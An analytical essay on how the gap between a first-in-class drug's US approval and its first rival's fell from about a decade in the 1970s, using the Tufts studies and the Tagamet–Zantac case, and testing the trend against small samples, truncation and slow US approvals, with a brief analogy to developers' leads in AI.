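# The shrinking lag between first-in-class drugs and follow-on rivals, and what it suggests about leads in AI

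## How a new drug reaches the market and what counts as a rival

After a company wins approval to sell the first drug that works in a new way, rival companies usually follow with drugs of the same kind. Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette of Tufts University measured how long the first company had the American market to itself in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (2004). That study and later ones by DiMasi and other colleagues found that the typical wait for a rival shrank from about a decade in the 1970s to between one and three years in most later groups of drugs. Interpreting those figures requires knowing what happens before a drug goes on sale and which later drugs count as its rivals. The ulcer medicine Tagamet is a good example because its history and that of its first competitor, Zantac, are easy to trace.

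### From target to approval

Most modern drugs work by attaching to one molecule in the body, called the drug's target, and changing what it does. The target is usually a protein. In the early 1960s doctors could offer ulcer patients little beyond alkalis, rest and bland food, with surgery to remove part of the stomach as a last resort. Too much stomach acid was a major cause of ulcers, and researchers knew that histamine, a substance found throughout the body, stimulates acid. But hay fever antihistamines did not reduce stomach acid. James Black, a pharmacologist at the British laboratory of the American company Smith Kline & French, suspected that the stomach had its own kind of histamine receptor (a protein to which a signalling substance binds) and wanted to block it.

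According to the American Chemical Society's *Tagamet* (1997), the company began the work in 1964. The chemists made variants of histamine, one of which triggered acid secretion without histamine's other effects. That proved the second receptor, now called H2, existed and gave the team its target. They then needed a molecule that would occupy the receptor without activating it. By 1968 they had made about 200 compounds, and none had shown any activity. Then a colleague, Michael Parsons, made the tests more sensitive, and the new tests showed that an existing compound partially blocked the receptor. Two more years of work led to burimamide, which blocked the receptor well but did not work when swallowed. Its successor, metiamide, worked by mouth, and in trials that began in 1973 it healed ulcers within three weeks. But it also caused agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells.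 The chemists had suspected that one part of the molecule might cause trouble and had a version ready with that part replaced. The company sold this version, cimetidine, as Tagamet.

A target is validated when there is good evidence that acting on it treats the disease. The H2 receptor was validated gradually. Burimamide showed that blocking it reduced stomach acid in people, and metiamide showed that reducing acid this way healed ulcers. Metiamide failed as a product, but the knowledge it produced was as useful to other companies as to Smith Kline.

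Companies generally patent a promising molecule early, often before testing it in people, so part of the patent's term passes during development. DiMasi and Paquette cite an average of about 11 to 12 years of protected sales. Tagamet had almost 17 years of patent protection after its American approval. Its patent ended on 17 May 1994, according to Heartland Science's profile of the chemist Graham Durant. Such a patent covers a molecule, a family of similar molecules or a way of making them. It does not stop another company from finding a different molecule that blocks the same receptor.

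In the United States, a company must then send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application (IND) before it begins research in people. The IND must include data from animal studies and on toxicity, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. After three phases of trials, the company files for approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that got through each stage between 2014 and 2023, using records from the data firm Citeline. The last column multiplies those shares.

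| Stage | What happens | Share that passes | Left of 100 that start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | First tests in people, mainly of safety and dose | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients; first real evidence on whether the drug works | 28% | 13 |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 participants; most of the safety data | 55% | 7 |
| Review | The FDA examines the company's application | 92% | 6.7 |

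So roughly 93 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials fail, and that excludes compounds that never reach trials, like most of Smith Kline's first 200. Other estimates of success are higher. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the usual benchmark from earlier analyses at a 10% success rate, but warned that those analyses suffered from short time windows and from biases in the phase-by-phase method. Estimates also differ on where drugs fail. The FDA says that only 25–30% get through Phase III, about half of Norstella's figure, while MedShadow's *Clinical Research Phase Studies* gives 70% for Phase I and 33% for Phase II. Multiplied together, these more traditional figures still come to 6 or 7%, so the overall success rate is more certain than the rate at any one stage.

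DiMasi and Paquette cite an average of 10 to 15 years from a drug's discovery to its approval. Phase II alone lasts from several months to two years, and Phase III trials run longer. Tagamet took 13 years from the start of its programme. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, reported that development times had lengthened again and now match their longest point of the past decade, while success rates have held steady.

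### What counts as a rival

The work that led to Zantac began after a lecture in 1972. David Jack ran research at Allen & Hanburys, part of the British company Glaxo, where his laboratory was trying to reduce stomach acid by blocking a hormone called gastrin. He knew that Black was working on histamine but doubted that it had much to do with normal acid secretion. That autumn he heard Black speak at Hatfield Polytechnic. Black had found that burimamide suppressed acid in a volunteer infused with histamine, and did so again when the infusion was a synthetic form of gastrin. If blocking histamine also stopped gastrin from working, there was little point in attacking gastrin. The next day Jack told his staff to stop working on gastrin. They turned to histamine and in 1976 found ranitidine, the active ingredient of Zantac.

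Jack told this story in the Royal College of Physicians and Oxford Brookes University's *Sir David Jack CBE FRS FRSE in interview with Dr Max Blythe* (2011), which Blythe recorded in 1997. He said histamine was a much easier project than gastrin because "I knew from [Black's] work it could be done". Some details may be slightly wrong, since he was speaking from memory after 25 years and blamed burimamide for the blood disorder that the chemical society's history attributes to metiamide. But the order of events is plausible, because Black published his results in *Nature* in the same year as the events Jack described.

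That remark fairly summarizes what evidence about a target is worth to a competitor. Smith Kline's chemists had worked for four years without knowing whether anything would block the receptor, a doubt Glaxo's chemists never had. Glaxo still had to find its own molecule and take it through trials, where it might have proved toxic. It was also taking a bigger risk than it seems in hindsight. When Jack changed course, the trials in which metiamide healed ulcers had not yet begun, so the target was only partly validated.

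Tagamet and Zantac belong to the same drug class. DiMasi and Paquette define a class as drugs that have a similar chemical structure or the same mechanism of action, and that doctors use mainly for the same conditions. Tagamet is the first-in-class drug because the FDA approved it before any other in the class. A drug can be first-in-class even if a competitor entered trials earlier. Any later drug in the class is a follow-on drug or, less politely, a me-too drug. Tagamet eventually had three follow-on drugs in the United States, which a business-school case from WDI Publishing lists as Zantac in 1983, Pepcid in 1986 and Axid in 1988.

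The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, notes that "follow-on" is sometimes used more loosely to mean a gradual improvement to an existing compound (ITIF (2025)). DiMasi and Paquette left out such improvements, such as a new salt or a new formulation of an old drug. They also dropped the few classes in which a single company sold every drug, since that company had no rival.

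A follow-on drug has a different active ingredient from the original, with its own patents and its own full set of trials, whereas a generic contains the same ingredient and its maker has to show that it has the same effect in the body. The same ingredient doesn't always have the same effect. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* recounts a 1967 scandal in which some patients who had taken generic versions of the antibiotic chloramphenicol had none of it in their blood, because the coating had kept the pills from dissolving. A follow-on can also reach the market sooner than a generic. Makers of generic cimetidine had to wait for the patent to end in 1994, and by then Zantac, a follow-on to cimetidine, had been on the American market for almost 11 years.

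### The gap

The gap is the time between US approval of the first drug in a class and US approval of the second. The FDA approved Tagamet on 16 August 1977 and Zantac on 9 June 1983, a gap of 5.8 years.

The measure is narrow. Tagamet went on sale in Britain in November 1976, but only American dates count. Pepcid and Axid don't affect the gap either, because it ends with the first competitor. Prilosec, another acid-reducing drug, won approval in September 1989, but it works by a different mechanism, so it started a new class. A doctor might well choose between Prilosec and Zantac for the same patient. DiMasi and Paquette acknowledge this kind of competition and call their definition conservative for leaving it out.

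The gap also differs from the time the second company needed. Glaxo took about ten and a half years to get from Black's lecture to American approval, and nearly five of those years had passed before Tagamet reached the American market. Because the gap is only the difference between two finishing times, it can't be used on its own to work out when either company started or how fast it worked. It also covers only drugs that succeeded in trials, so it leaves out a rival that began early but failed in Phase III.

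One class is weak evidence, so the Tufts researchers grouped classes into cohorts by the period in which the first drug was approved. The class that includes Tagamet and Zantac belongs to the 1970s cohort.

### Why economists measured it

The argument over me-too drugs goes back to hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee held in the late 1950s and early 1960s on drug prices and monopoly power. One worry at the time was "molecular modification", in which a company alters an approved drug slightly and sells the result as its own. Kefauver wanted cheaper drugs, but as *Orphans in the Market* recounts, his original bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster, and the version that Congress passed in October 1962 had lost most of its provisions on price competition. The law made the FDA the gatekeeper of drug development and required costly trials, which made every new drug more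 expensive to develop, including me-too drugs. Before the law passed, companies could give experimental drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as they labelled them as experimental. The IND process dates from 1963.

Critics continued to argue after the bill that research on follow-on drugs was largely duplicative and that companies should spend the money on something new. In 2002 the physicians Arnold Relman and Marcia Angell, whom DiMasi and Paquette quote, proposed that approval should depend partly on whether a drug adds something useful to the existing drugs of its type. Companies would then have no incentive to make me-too drugs. Defenders reply that patients respond differently to drugs in the same class and that competitors bring prices down. Zantac supports their case, at least by Jack's account, though he was not a neutral judge of his own drug. He said that it interfered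 less than Tagamet with the way the liver breaks down other medicines, and that patients could take it twice a day instead of four or five times.

Calling these drugs copies implies that companies start work only after the first drug has won approval, which is post-approval imitation. In parallel development, rivals work on the same target before any of them has an approved drug. By that definition Zantac was developed in parallel, even though Jack took the idea from Black. Applied Clinical Trials' *Me-Too's Struggle* (2010), a summary of later Tufts research, describes post-approval imitation as a common belief and rejects it. Much of the policy argument depends on which account is right. A higher hurdle for latecomers would discourage copying if companies wait, but if they work in parallel, it would penalise those that were years into a programme when another company happened to finish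 first.

The gap is useful evidence because development takes so long. A company that started from nothing on the day of the first approval could hardly have its own drug on sale two years later. Economists were also interested in the gap more generally, because the time before a first competitor arrives is a sign of how hard a market is to enter. DiMasi and Paquette report that Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort had already measured it for 46 American innovations across many industries and found that the average fell from about 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to a little under 3.5 years in 1967–86.

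People who study AI ask a similar question about a developer's lead, which is the time between when it reaches a capability and when the next developer does. In the case of drugs, researchers can measure how long a first success stays unmatched, using official approval dates that go back to the 1960s.

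## What the Tufts studies found

Early attempts to measure the gap relied on very few drugs. DiMasi and Paquette describe two that the Office of Health Economics in London published in the late 1990s. H. E. Kettler cited a consulting firm's figures showing that the wait for a first follow-on drug fell from ten years in the 1960s to three months in the 1990s. But the firm looked at only ten first-in-class drugs across nearly 30 years, and there was no sign that it had picked them at random or tried to find them all. Towse and Leighton studied 19 classes in Britain and found a mean wait of 6.5 years for the 1960s, 2.5 for the 1970s and 2.0 for the 1990s. Their figure for the 1970s came from just two classes, and in the American data the 1970s were the slowest decade.

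### Seventy-two drug classes

DiMasi and Paquette tried to compile as complete a list of drug classes as they could. They started from Tufts databases of new drugs approved in the United States since 1960, including biological products such as genetically engineered insulin. They looked for first-in-class drugs approved by the end of 1998 and followed each class through 2003, which left five years for a rival to appear in even the newest class. To decide which drugs belonged in the same class, they consulted reference books, FDA material and commercial databases of drugs in development.

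The list includes only classes with at least two approved drugs. It therefore omits first-in-class drugs that never had a rival and those whose first rival arrived after 2003, which could make the gaps in the latest classes look shorter than they were.

The search found 72 classes and 235 follow-on drugs, or 4.3 drugs per class counting the first. The median class had only three drugs, but a few crowded classes, the largest with 16, raised the average. About 80% of the first-in-class drugs had received a priority rating from the FDA, which means the agency expected them to improve on existing treatments. Only seven had orphan status, which the FDA gives to drugs for rare diseases. Markets for such drugs are usually too small to support several similar products. So the results mostly describe drugs that looked important when they arrived and had many potential patients.

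The median gap fell from 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that began in 1995–98. The mean fell less, by 78%, from 8.2 years to 1.8. Both 1970s figures exclude two classes with gaps of around 20 years, which DiMasi and Paquette treated as outliers.

They also tested whether chance could explain the differences between cohorts. If every cohort had the same true mean gap, differences this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. A second test, which uses only the ranking of the gaps and so gives less weight to extreme values, put the figure at one in 2,000. These results are strong evidence that the cohorts differ, but neither test shows whether each cohort was faster than the one before.

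### The trend line

To estimate how fast the gap was shrinking, DiMasi and Paquette fitted a straight line to the data. For classes that began between 1970 and 1998, the line is:

gap in years = 713.34 − 0.3564 × year of first approval

The first number only sets the height of the line. The second is the slope, which means the expected gap shrinks by a little over four months each year, or 3.6 years per decade. On this line, the gap is about 9.5 years for a class that began in 1975 and 2.3 years for one that began in 1995. DiMasi and Paquette repeated the analysis with and without the 1960s and the late 1990s.

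| Classes included | Fall in the gap per decade | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–94 | 2.0 years | 0.15 |
| 1960–98 | 2.2 years | 0.25 |
| 1970–94 | 3.8 years | 0.28 |
| 1970–98 | 3.6 years | 0.36 |

All four slopes are statistically significant. Leaving out the late 1990s changes them little, which is reassuring because classes from those years are the most likely to be missing slow rivals. But leaving out the 1960s nearly doubles the slope, because the line then starts in the slowest decade.

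R² is the share of the variation in gaps explained by the year of first approval. It is at most 36%, so the date leaves most of the difference between classes unexplained. The slope is also uncertain, and its standard error for 1970–98 implies a plausible range of roughly 2.3 to 4.8 years per decade.

The line is also useless for forecasting, because the predicted lag reaches zero for classes that began in 2001 and is negative after that, which would mean the second drug arrived before the first. DiMasi and Paquette tried several curves, but the straight line fitted about as well as some and much better than the rest.

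### Differences within a cohort

DiMasi and Paquette's list of approval dates for all 72 classes shows how much the gap varied among drugs of the same period. In the 1995–98 cohort, it ranged from zero to 6.7 years. The fertility hormones Gonal-F and Follistim were approved on the same day in September 1997, and Aggrastat and Integrilin, which prevent blood clots, were approved four days apart. Vioxx was approved less than five months after Celebrex, another painkiller. But Levitra was approved more than five years after Viagra, and Remodulin 6.7 years after Flolan, a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs.

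With so much variation and only 18 classes, the median of 1.2 years is less precise than it looks. It is the midpoint of the two middle gaps, 0.9 and 1.6 years, so one more class could have moved it to either figure.

Fast rivals existed before the 1990s. Edecrin, for example, followed the diuretic Lasix by six months in 1967. But they became much more common. Half of the 1995–98 classes had a rival within a year, compared with eight of the 54 earlier ones. Gaps of ten years or more also became rarer, falling from 11 of the 20 classes from the 1960s and 1970s to two of the 19 from the 1980s. No class from the 1990s had such a gap, though one that began after 1993 could not have shown it by the end of 2003.

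The trend need not hold within one field, as drugs for stomach acid show. Zantac followed Tagamet after 5.8 years, the fourth-shortest gap of the 1970s. Prilosec started a new class in 1989, and Prevacid followed after 5.7 years, the fourth-longest of the 14 gaps in its cohort.

### Third and fourth drugs

DiMasi and Paquette also measured how long the third and fourth drugs took to arrive. Each wait in this table runs from the approval of the previous drug in the class, and the number of classes is in brackets.

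| First drug approved in | Median wait from second drug to third | Median wait from third drug to fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 16.1 years (9) | 5.1 years (5) |
| 1970s | 4.2 years (10) | 3.7 years (5) |
| 1980s | 3.4 years (17) | 2.0 years (13) |
| 1990–98 | 1.7 years (22) | 0.9 years (9) |

These waits fell in every decade, but the gap itself grew between the 1960s and the 1970s. This may be partly because the table sorts classes by the date of their first drug. Classes that began in the 1970s often got their second drug in the 1980s, as Tagamet's did, so their wait for a third came when follow-on drugs were arriving faster.

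The samples are small, especially for fourth drugs, and the most recent classes had little time for a fourth drug to reach the market. Still, the pattern suggests that the lag shrank for the third and fourth drugs in a class as well as for the second.

Later drugs were not always worse. DiMasi and Paquette used the FDA's priority ratings to gauge quality, combining the agency's older three-grade scale with the two-grade scale that replaced it in 1992. About a third of follow-on drugs received a priority rating, and 57% of classes had at least one that did. Of the 75 follow-on drugs with that rating, 16 were the fourth follow-on or later in their class. The rating is only a loose guide to quality, because the FDA assigns it before doctors have much experience with a drug and uses it to manage its own workload. But follow-on drugs have a harder time earning it, because a similar treatment is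 already on sale.

### The later updates

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (CSDD), where DiMasi was director of economic analysis, published an update five years later. Tufts CSDD (2009) reported a median gap of 2.5 years in the early 2000s and presented this as a dramatic fall from 10.2 years in the 1970s. The comparison is correct but omits the late 1990s. The gap had doubled from the 1.2 years that DiMasi and Paquette had found for 1995–98.

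The wait between the second drug and the third kept falling, to a median of 1.1 years for 2000–03. For classes from the 1990s, the wait between the third drug and the fourth was 1.3 years in the update, up from 0.9 in the earlier study, probably because the extra time allowed some slower drugs to be counted. Other figures also changed. Applied Clinical Trials reported means from the new analysis of nine years for the 1960s and 2.3 for the 2000s. The class list in the 2004 study gives a mean of 7.2 years for the 1960s, so the researchers had probably changed which classes they included.

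In *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, DiMasi and Faden (2011) covered five decades of new drug classes, using patent filings as well as development histories. They mainly examined whether follow-on drugs come from a race or from imitation, and concluded in favor of a race.

DiMasi and Chakravarthy (2016), in *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes*, examined a newer set of 43 classes with 79 later drugs and found a median gap of 2.7 years. A Tufts press release from November 2015, published in Applied Clinical Trials as *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing*, gives the same median for classes that began in 1998–2011. It covers 40 classes rather than 43, so the researchers may have added three before the journal article. The release describes the 2.7 years as the time by which half of all competing products had launched, but the journal article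 makes clear that it is the median for the second drug only.

In a separate report on the 40 classes, Applied Clinical Trials gave a median lag of 4.7 years for classes that began in 1998–2004 and 2.3 years for those that began in 2005–2011. A quarter of second drugs arrived in less than six months, and three-quarters within 3.7 years. In the 1995–98 cohort, the middle half of the lags ran from 0.2 to 2.8 years. So the fastest rivals arrived about as quickly as before, and the typical wait grew because the slower ones took longer.

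Accounts of the release differ on how crowded these classes became. Applied Clinical Trials reported that nearly half eventually had three or more competitors, while Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, reported that nearly half had three or more products on the market by 2014. Mezher's version is more plausible because the 40 classes had 108 approved drugs in total, which is too few for half of them to have had a first drug and three competitors.

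### All the cohorts together

The table below combines the studies. DiMasi and Paquette published the averages for the 1970s and 1995–98, and the other figures from their study are calculated from their class list.

| First drug approved in | Source | Classes | Median gap (years) | Mean gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | DiMasi and Paquette | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1970s | DiMasi and Paquette | 11, of which 9 in the averages | 10.2 | 8.2 |
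| 1980–84 | DiMasi and Paquette | 5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 1985–89 | DiMasi and Paquette | 14 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1990–94 | DiMasi and Paquette | 15 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1995–98 | DiMasi and Paquette | 18 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Early 2000s | Tufts CSDD | not given | 2.5 | not given |
| 1998–2004 | Applied Clinical Trials | part of 40 | 4.7 | not given |
| 2005–2011 | Applied Clinical Trials | part of 40 | 2.3 | not given |
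| 1998–2011 | DiMasi and Chakravarthy | 43 | 2.7 | not given |

The gap rose between the 1960s and the 1970s, fell for about two decades, rose again around the turn of the century and then fell partway back. The best-known comparison, 10.2 years to 1.2, is between the highest and lowest points in the series. "A year or two" best describes the late 1990s. The other medians since 1985 are between 2.3 and 4.7 years. These are still much shorter than the gaps of the 1970s, but a first-in-class drug with three years to itself is in a different commercial position from one with 14 months.

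The figures for the early 2000s are hard to reconcile. The 2009 update put the median at 2.5 years, while the later analysis put it at 4.7 for 1998–2004, a slightly longer period that includes the same years. The extra years don't seem to explain the difference. DiMasi and Paquette's list has six classes that began in 1998, and five of them had gaps of less than three years. If the later analysis kept those classes, they would have lowered its median, so most of the classes from 1999–2004 must have had gaps longer than 4.7 years.

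A more likely explanation is that the researchers had about five more years to observe slow rivals by the time of the later analysis. They may also have defined the drug classes differently. Either way, the 4.7 deserves more weight than the 2.5 as a description of those years because it is based on a longer observation period. It also makes the low figure for the late 1990s look more like an exception.

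The mix of drugs may have changed as well. DiMasi and Paquette counted 48 first-in-class drugs approved after the orphan drug law took effect in 1983, seven of which had orphan status. In the later study, according to Mezher, 34% of the follow-on drugs had an orphan designation. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is for first-in-class drugs and the other is for follow-ons. But if classes for rare diseases did become more common, the recent cohorts differ from the older ones in the kinds of diseases they treat as well as in their dates.

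### Since 2011

No one seems to have published a measurement of the gap for classes that began after 2011. The closest evidence is an IQVIA analysis in pharmaphorum's *Is the launch environment really more competitive now?* (2022). IQVIA counted how often new drugs launched in five of the best-selling types of drug from each of three overlapping eras. The types that dominated 1997–2005, such as statins and the antidepressants related to Prozac, had about one launch every three years. Those that dominated 2000–2015 had one every two years, and those that dominated 2015–2021 had almost one a year. The average number of products after 16 years rose from six to 12.

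This supports the idea that competition has continued to intensify, but it doesn't measure the gap. IQVIA chose types of drug that had become enormous markets, which attract the most competitors. Some of its categories are also much broader than a Tufts class. It treated HIV antivirals as a single category, for example, while DiMasi and Paquette listed three classes of them. A new kind of HIV drug counts as another competitor in IQVIA's analysis, but would start a new class in theirs. Some of the launches in the most recent group also date back to 1995, so the comparison does not isolate drugs approved in the past decade.

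Cancer drugs show a similar trend. *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers approvals from 2009 to 2020. The share of approvals that relied on a new mechanism of action fell from 38% to 12% over that period, even though the total number of approvals grew. On average, the FDA approved drugs for fewer than four new targets a year. Follow-on drugs therefore made up a growing share of approvals, but these figures don't measure how soon each new drug's first rival arrived.

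Much of the data needed to study a newer cohort already exists. Jihye Han and Aaron Kesselheim examined 186 first-in-class drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. They studied how long the agency's reviews took, not when competitors appeared, but someone could use the same list to find the first rival to each drug. Rivals to the drugs approved in 2013 have now had 13 years to appear, longer than DiMasi and Paquette allowed for any class that began after 1990. Rivals to those approved in 2023 have had only about three.

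## How much of the fall is real

The best-known estimate is that the median gap fell from 10.2 years to 1.2. It compares nine earlier drug classes with 18 later ones, and the researchers had followed the earlier classes for about four times as long. It leaves out every first-in-class drug that never gained a rival, and it uses American approval dates from a time when many drugs reached Europe first. Each of these could make the fall look larger than it was.

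### Small numbers

The 1970s cohort has 11 classes, but DiMasi and Paquette dropped two from its averages: the rifamycin antibiotics, with a gap of 21.6 years, and the class that began with the breast cancer drug Nolvadex, with a gap of 19.4. Dropping them makes the reported fall slightly smaller. With both included, the cohort's median rises from 10.2 years to 10.5 and its mean from 8.2 to 10.5.

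The 1970s median is based on only nine classes, so luck could have affected it. None of the nine has a gap between 5.8 and 10.2 years, so two more classes with quick rivals would have lowered the median to 5.8. Ranking the gaps gives a rough margin of error. If the true median were above 12.7 years, the second-longest gap, at least eight of the nine classes would have fallen below it by chance. The probability of that is about 2%, the same as getting eight or more heads in nine coin tosses. The same reasoning at the low end gives a range of 3.6 to 12.7 years for the true 1970s median. For 1995–98, the range is 0.2 to 2.8 years. Both ranges are wide, but they don't overlap.

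The 1960s offer a check on the starting point, but that sample is also small, with only nine classes and a median lag of 7.2 years. The apparent rise between the 1960s and the 1970s could easily be noise. Pooling all 20 classes from the two decades gives a median of 10.4 years, or 8.7 without the two outliers, so "about a decade" is a fair description of the early period, though on the high side.

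With samples this small, the results also depend on how drugs are divided into classes. DiMasi and Paquette split the quinolone antibiotics into three generations and counted each as a class. The first generation had a gap of 11.3 years, the second 1.0 and the third 0.9. Treating all quinolones as one class would keep the long gap from 1964 and drop the two short ones from 1986 and 1996. The late 1990s cohort also includes two genetically engineered hormones, glucagon and the fertility hormone follitropin. In both cases, rival companies released versions of the same natural hormone within three months of each other. These fit the definition of a class, but most people would not think of them as a breakthrough and its imitators. Without the two hormones and the third-generation quinolones, the median gap for 1995–98 rises from 1.2 years to 1.7.

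### Truncation

DiMasi and Paquette's study ends in 2003, so it leaves out any rival that arrived later. They could see gaps of up to 28 years for a class that began in 1975, but only about seven years for one that began in 1996. Long gaps are therefore missing mainly from the recent classes, which would make the typical gap appear to shrink even if nothing had changed.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose that in every period the gaps followed an exponential distribution with a mean of eight years. This means that the chance of a rival arriving in the next month is always the same, however long the first drug has been alone. Half of all rivals would then arrive within 5.5 years, but some would take 20 or more. If the true mean is μ and the study follows a class for T years, the median of the gaps it can see is:

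observed median = −μ × ln(½ × (1 + e^(−T/μ)))

With 28 years of follow-up, the study would catch 97% of the rivals and find a median lag of 5.3 years, but with seven years it would catch 58% and find a median of 2.8 years. The table applies the formula to each cohort, using the approximate follow-up for a class from the middle of the period.

| First drug approved in | Follow-up (years) | Median if the true mean were always 8 years | Median in the Tufts data |
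|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 28 | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| 1980–84 | 21 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 1985–89 | 16 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 1990–94 | 11 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1995–98 | 7 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

So truncation alone could have cut the median almost in half, but under this model it could not have produced a median of 1.2 years. The median within a seven-year window never rises above 3.5 years, however slow rivals are, and it falls to 1.2 only if the true mean lag is about 1.8 years.

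The figures for 1985–94 are closer to what truncation would produce, but the individual gaps for 1990–94 are evidence against that explanation. If the true mean had been eight years, about four of the 15 rivals should have arrived more than 6.1 years after the first drug. None did, although DiMasi and Paquette followed these classes for at least nine years.

Real gaps may not follow an exponential distribution, so the same test should also be run on actual drugs. If DiMasi and Paquette had followed the 20 classes from the 1960s and 1970s for only seven years each, they would have found eight of them, with a median gap of 2.6 years. That is the fairest figure to compare with the 1.2 years for the late 1990s, and it makes the fall look much smaller. But the short window would also have hidden the other 12 classes. If the late 1990s were like the earlier decades, the data should be missing about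 27 classes with slow rivals, in addition to the 18 classes that DiMasi and Paquette found.

A search of commercial databases for similar compounds in clinical trials found a possible rival for only five of the drugs approved in 1995–98 that had no follow-on drug. Three of the five were orphan drugs. Most drugs in trials fail, so some of these rivals would probably never reach the market. Even if all five did, and all after long gaps, the median lag for the cohort would rise only from 1.2 years to 1.7.

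The search would have missed any rival that had not yet entered trials. But a drug that reaches the market 10 or 11 years after the first in its class is usually in trials by the seventh year, and half of the 12 hidden classes from the earlier decades had gaps of less than 12 years. If the late 1990s had been similar, the search should have found more than five.

DiMasi and Paquette also argued that companies have little reason to enter a class late. Cheap generic copies of a first-in-class drug appear when its patent protection ends, about 11 or 12 years after approval, and by then a newer class may have replaced the old one. This argument was stronger in the 1990s than before, because a 1984 law had made generics easier to sell. But some companies did enter late in the past. In two classes from the late 1980s, the second drug arrived more than ten years after the first. And if late rivals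 give up, the first drug permanently remains the only one in its class, which would not be a sign of faster competition.

The later fall that Applied Clinical Trials reported, from 4.7 years to 2.3, is more vulnerable to truncation because the 1998–2004 classes had about 13 years of follow-up and the 2005–2011 classes had about six. If the mean lag were eight years in both periods, the formula would give medians of 4.1 and 2.5 years. Most of the reported fall could therefore have appeared even if rivals were arriving no faster.

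### Drugs that never had a rival

The Tufts studies include only classes with at least two drugs, so they measure how long the first rival took to arrive when one did. They don't show how likely a rival is to arrive at all, which a company about to launch a first-in-class drug would also want to know.

The standard way to handle this is survival analysis, named for its use in medical studies of how long patients live, where some are still alive when the trial ends. It counts a drug with no rival after seven years as having a gap of at least seven years. Each time a first rival appears, the researcher calculates what fraction of the drugs that were still alone have just gained one, and reduces the estimated share still alone by that fraction. A drug that never gains a rival counts in these calculations until its observation period ends.

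In a hypothetical group of ten first-in-class drugs, each observed for seven years, four get rivals, after one, two, three and six years, and the other six get none. The Tufts method would use only those four and give a median gap of 2.5 years. A survival analysis would include all ten. The share still without a rival would fall to 90%, 80%, 70% and then 60%, and because it never reaches half, the median would be longer than seven years.

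Neither DiMasi and Paquette nor the later studies reported how many first-in-class drugs had no rival. A rough comparison suggests that many had none. Han and Kesselheim listed 186 first-in-class drugs for 2013–2023, or 17 a year. The Tufts studies found 4.5 classes a year for 1995–98 and about three a year for 1998–2011. Definitions differ, and recent approvals include many more drugs for rare diseases, but a large share of first-in-class drugs probably never entered the Tufts data.

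Leaving out first-in-class drugs without a rival affects the trend only if their share changed. Six of the 20 classes from the 1960s and 1970s (30%) had a rival within five years, compared with 16 of the 18 from 1995–98 (89%). If the same proportion of drugs were left out of both periods, both percentages would be too high, but the later one would still be about three times the earlier one. Even if none were missing from the earlier decades, about 35 would have to be missing from 1995–98 for the difference to disappear.

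The second condition is implausible because it would mean that the FDA approved only one first-in-class drug a year for two decades and that every one eventually had a rival. But the share of drugs without a rival may well have grown, because orphan drugs, which seldom have one, became more common after 1983. The late 1990s could have had both faster competition for drugs with large markets and more drugs with no competition, but a median based only on drugs that had rivals can't show the increase in drugs without them.

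### Slow approval in the United States

In the 1960s and 1970s, many drugs were on sale in Europe years before Americans could buy them. This delay widens the gap between the first and second drugs in a class only if the second drug is delayed longer. If both reach the United States two years late, the gap stays the same.

Beta-blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease, are the clearest case. The FDA approved Inderal in November 1967 and the second beta-blocker, Lopressor, in August 1978, a gap of 10.7 years. Towse and Leighton's chapter in the Office of Health Economics' *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1999) dates Inderal's British launch to August 1965 and that of its first rival, Trasicor, to July 1970, a gap of only 4.9 years. Britain had at least eight beta-blockers by the time the United States had a second. Rivals had developed competing drugs fairly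 quickly, so the American gap mostly reflects how long those drugs took to reach the United States.

However, beta-blockers belong to the 1960s cohort. Using the British gap for them would lower that decade's median from 7.2 years to 4.9, but it would not change the 1970s median of 10.2. The table compares 12 classes that are defined in roughly the same way on the British and Tufts lists, to show how widespread the problem was. The first two drugs in a class are not always the same in both countries, and the British dates are for launch rather than approval.

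| Class | First US approval | US gap (years) | British gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | 1967 | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| First-generation cephalosporin antibiotics | 1971 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| H2 blockers (Tagamet) | 1977 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| ACE inhibitors, for high blood pressure | 1981 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Calcium channel blockers | 1981 | 0.4 | 10.3 |
| Statins | 1987 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Antidepressants related to Prozac | 1987 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
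| Proton pump inhibitors (Prilosec) | 1989 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Triazole antifungals | 1990 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 5-HT3 blockers, for nausea | 1991 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Triptans, for migraine | 1992 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Angiotensin receptor blockers | 1995 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The gap was longer in the United States than in Britain in nine of the 12 classes, usually by about a year. For example, Tagamet reached the United States nine months after Britain and Zantac 20 months after, which added 11 months to the gap. The American gap was shorter for calcium channel blockers because American regulators approved the first one 14 years after it went on sale in Britain, and by then a rival was almost ready too. The class took a decade to gain a second drug in Britain, but it appears in the American data as one of the fastest of the 1980s.

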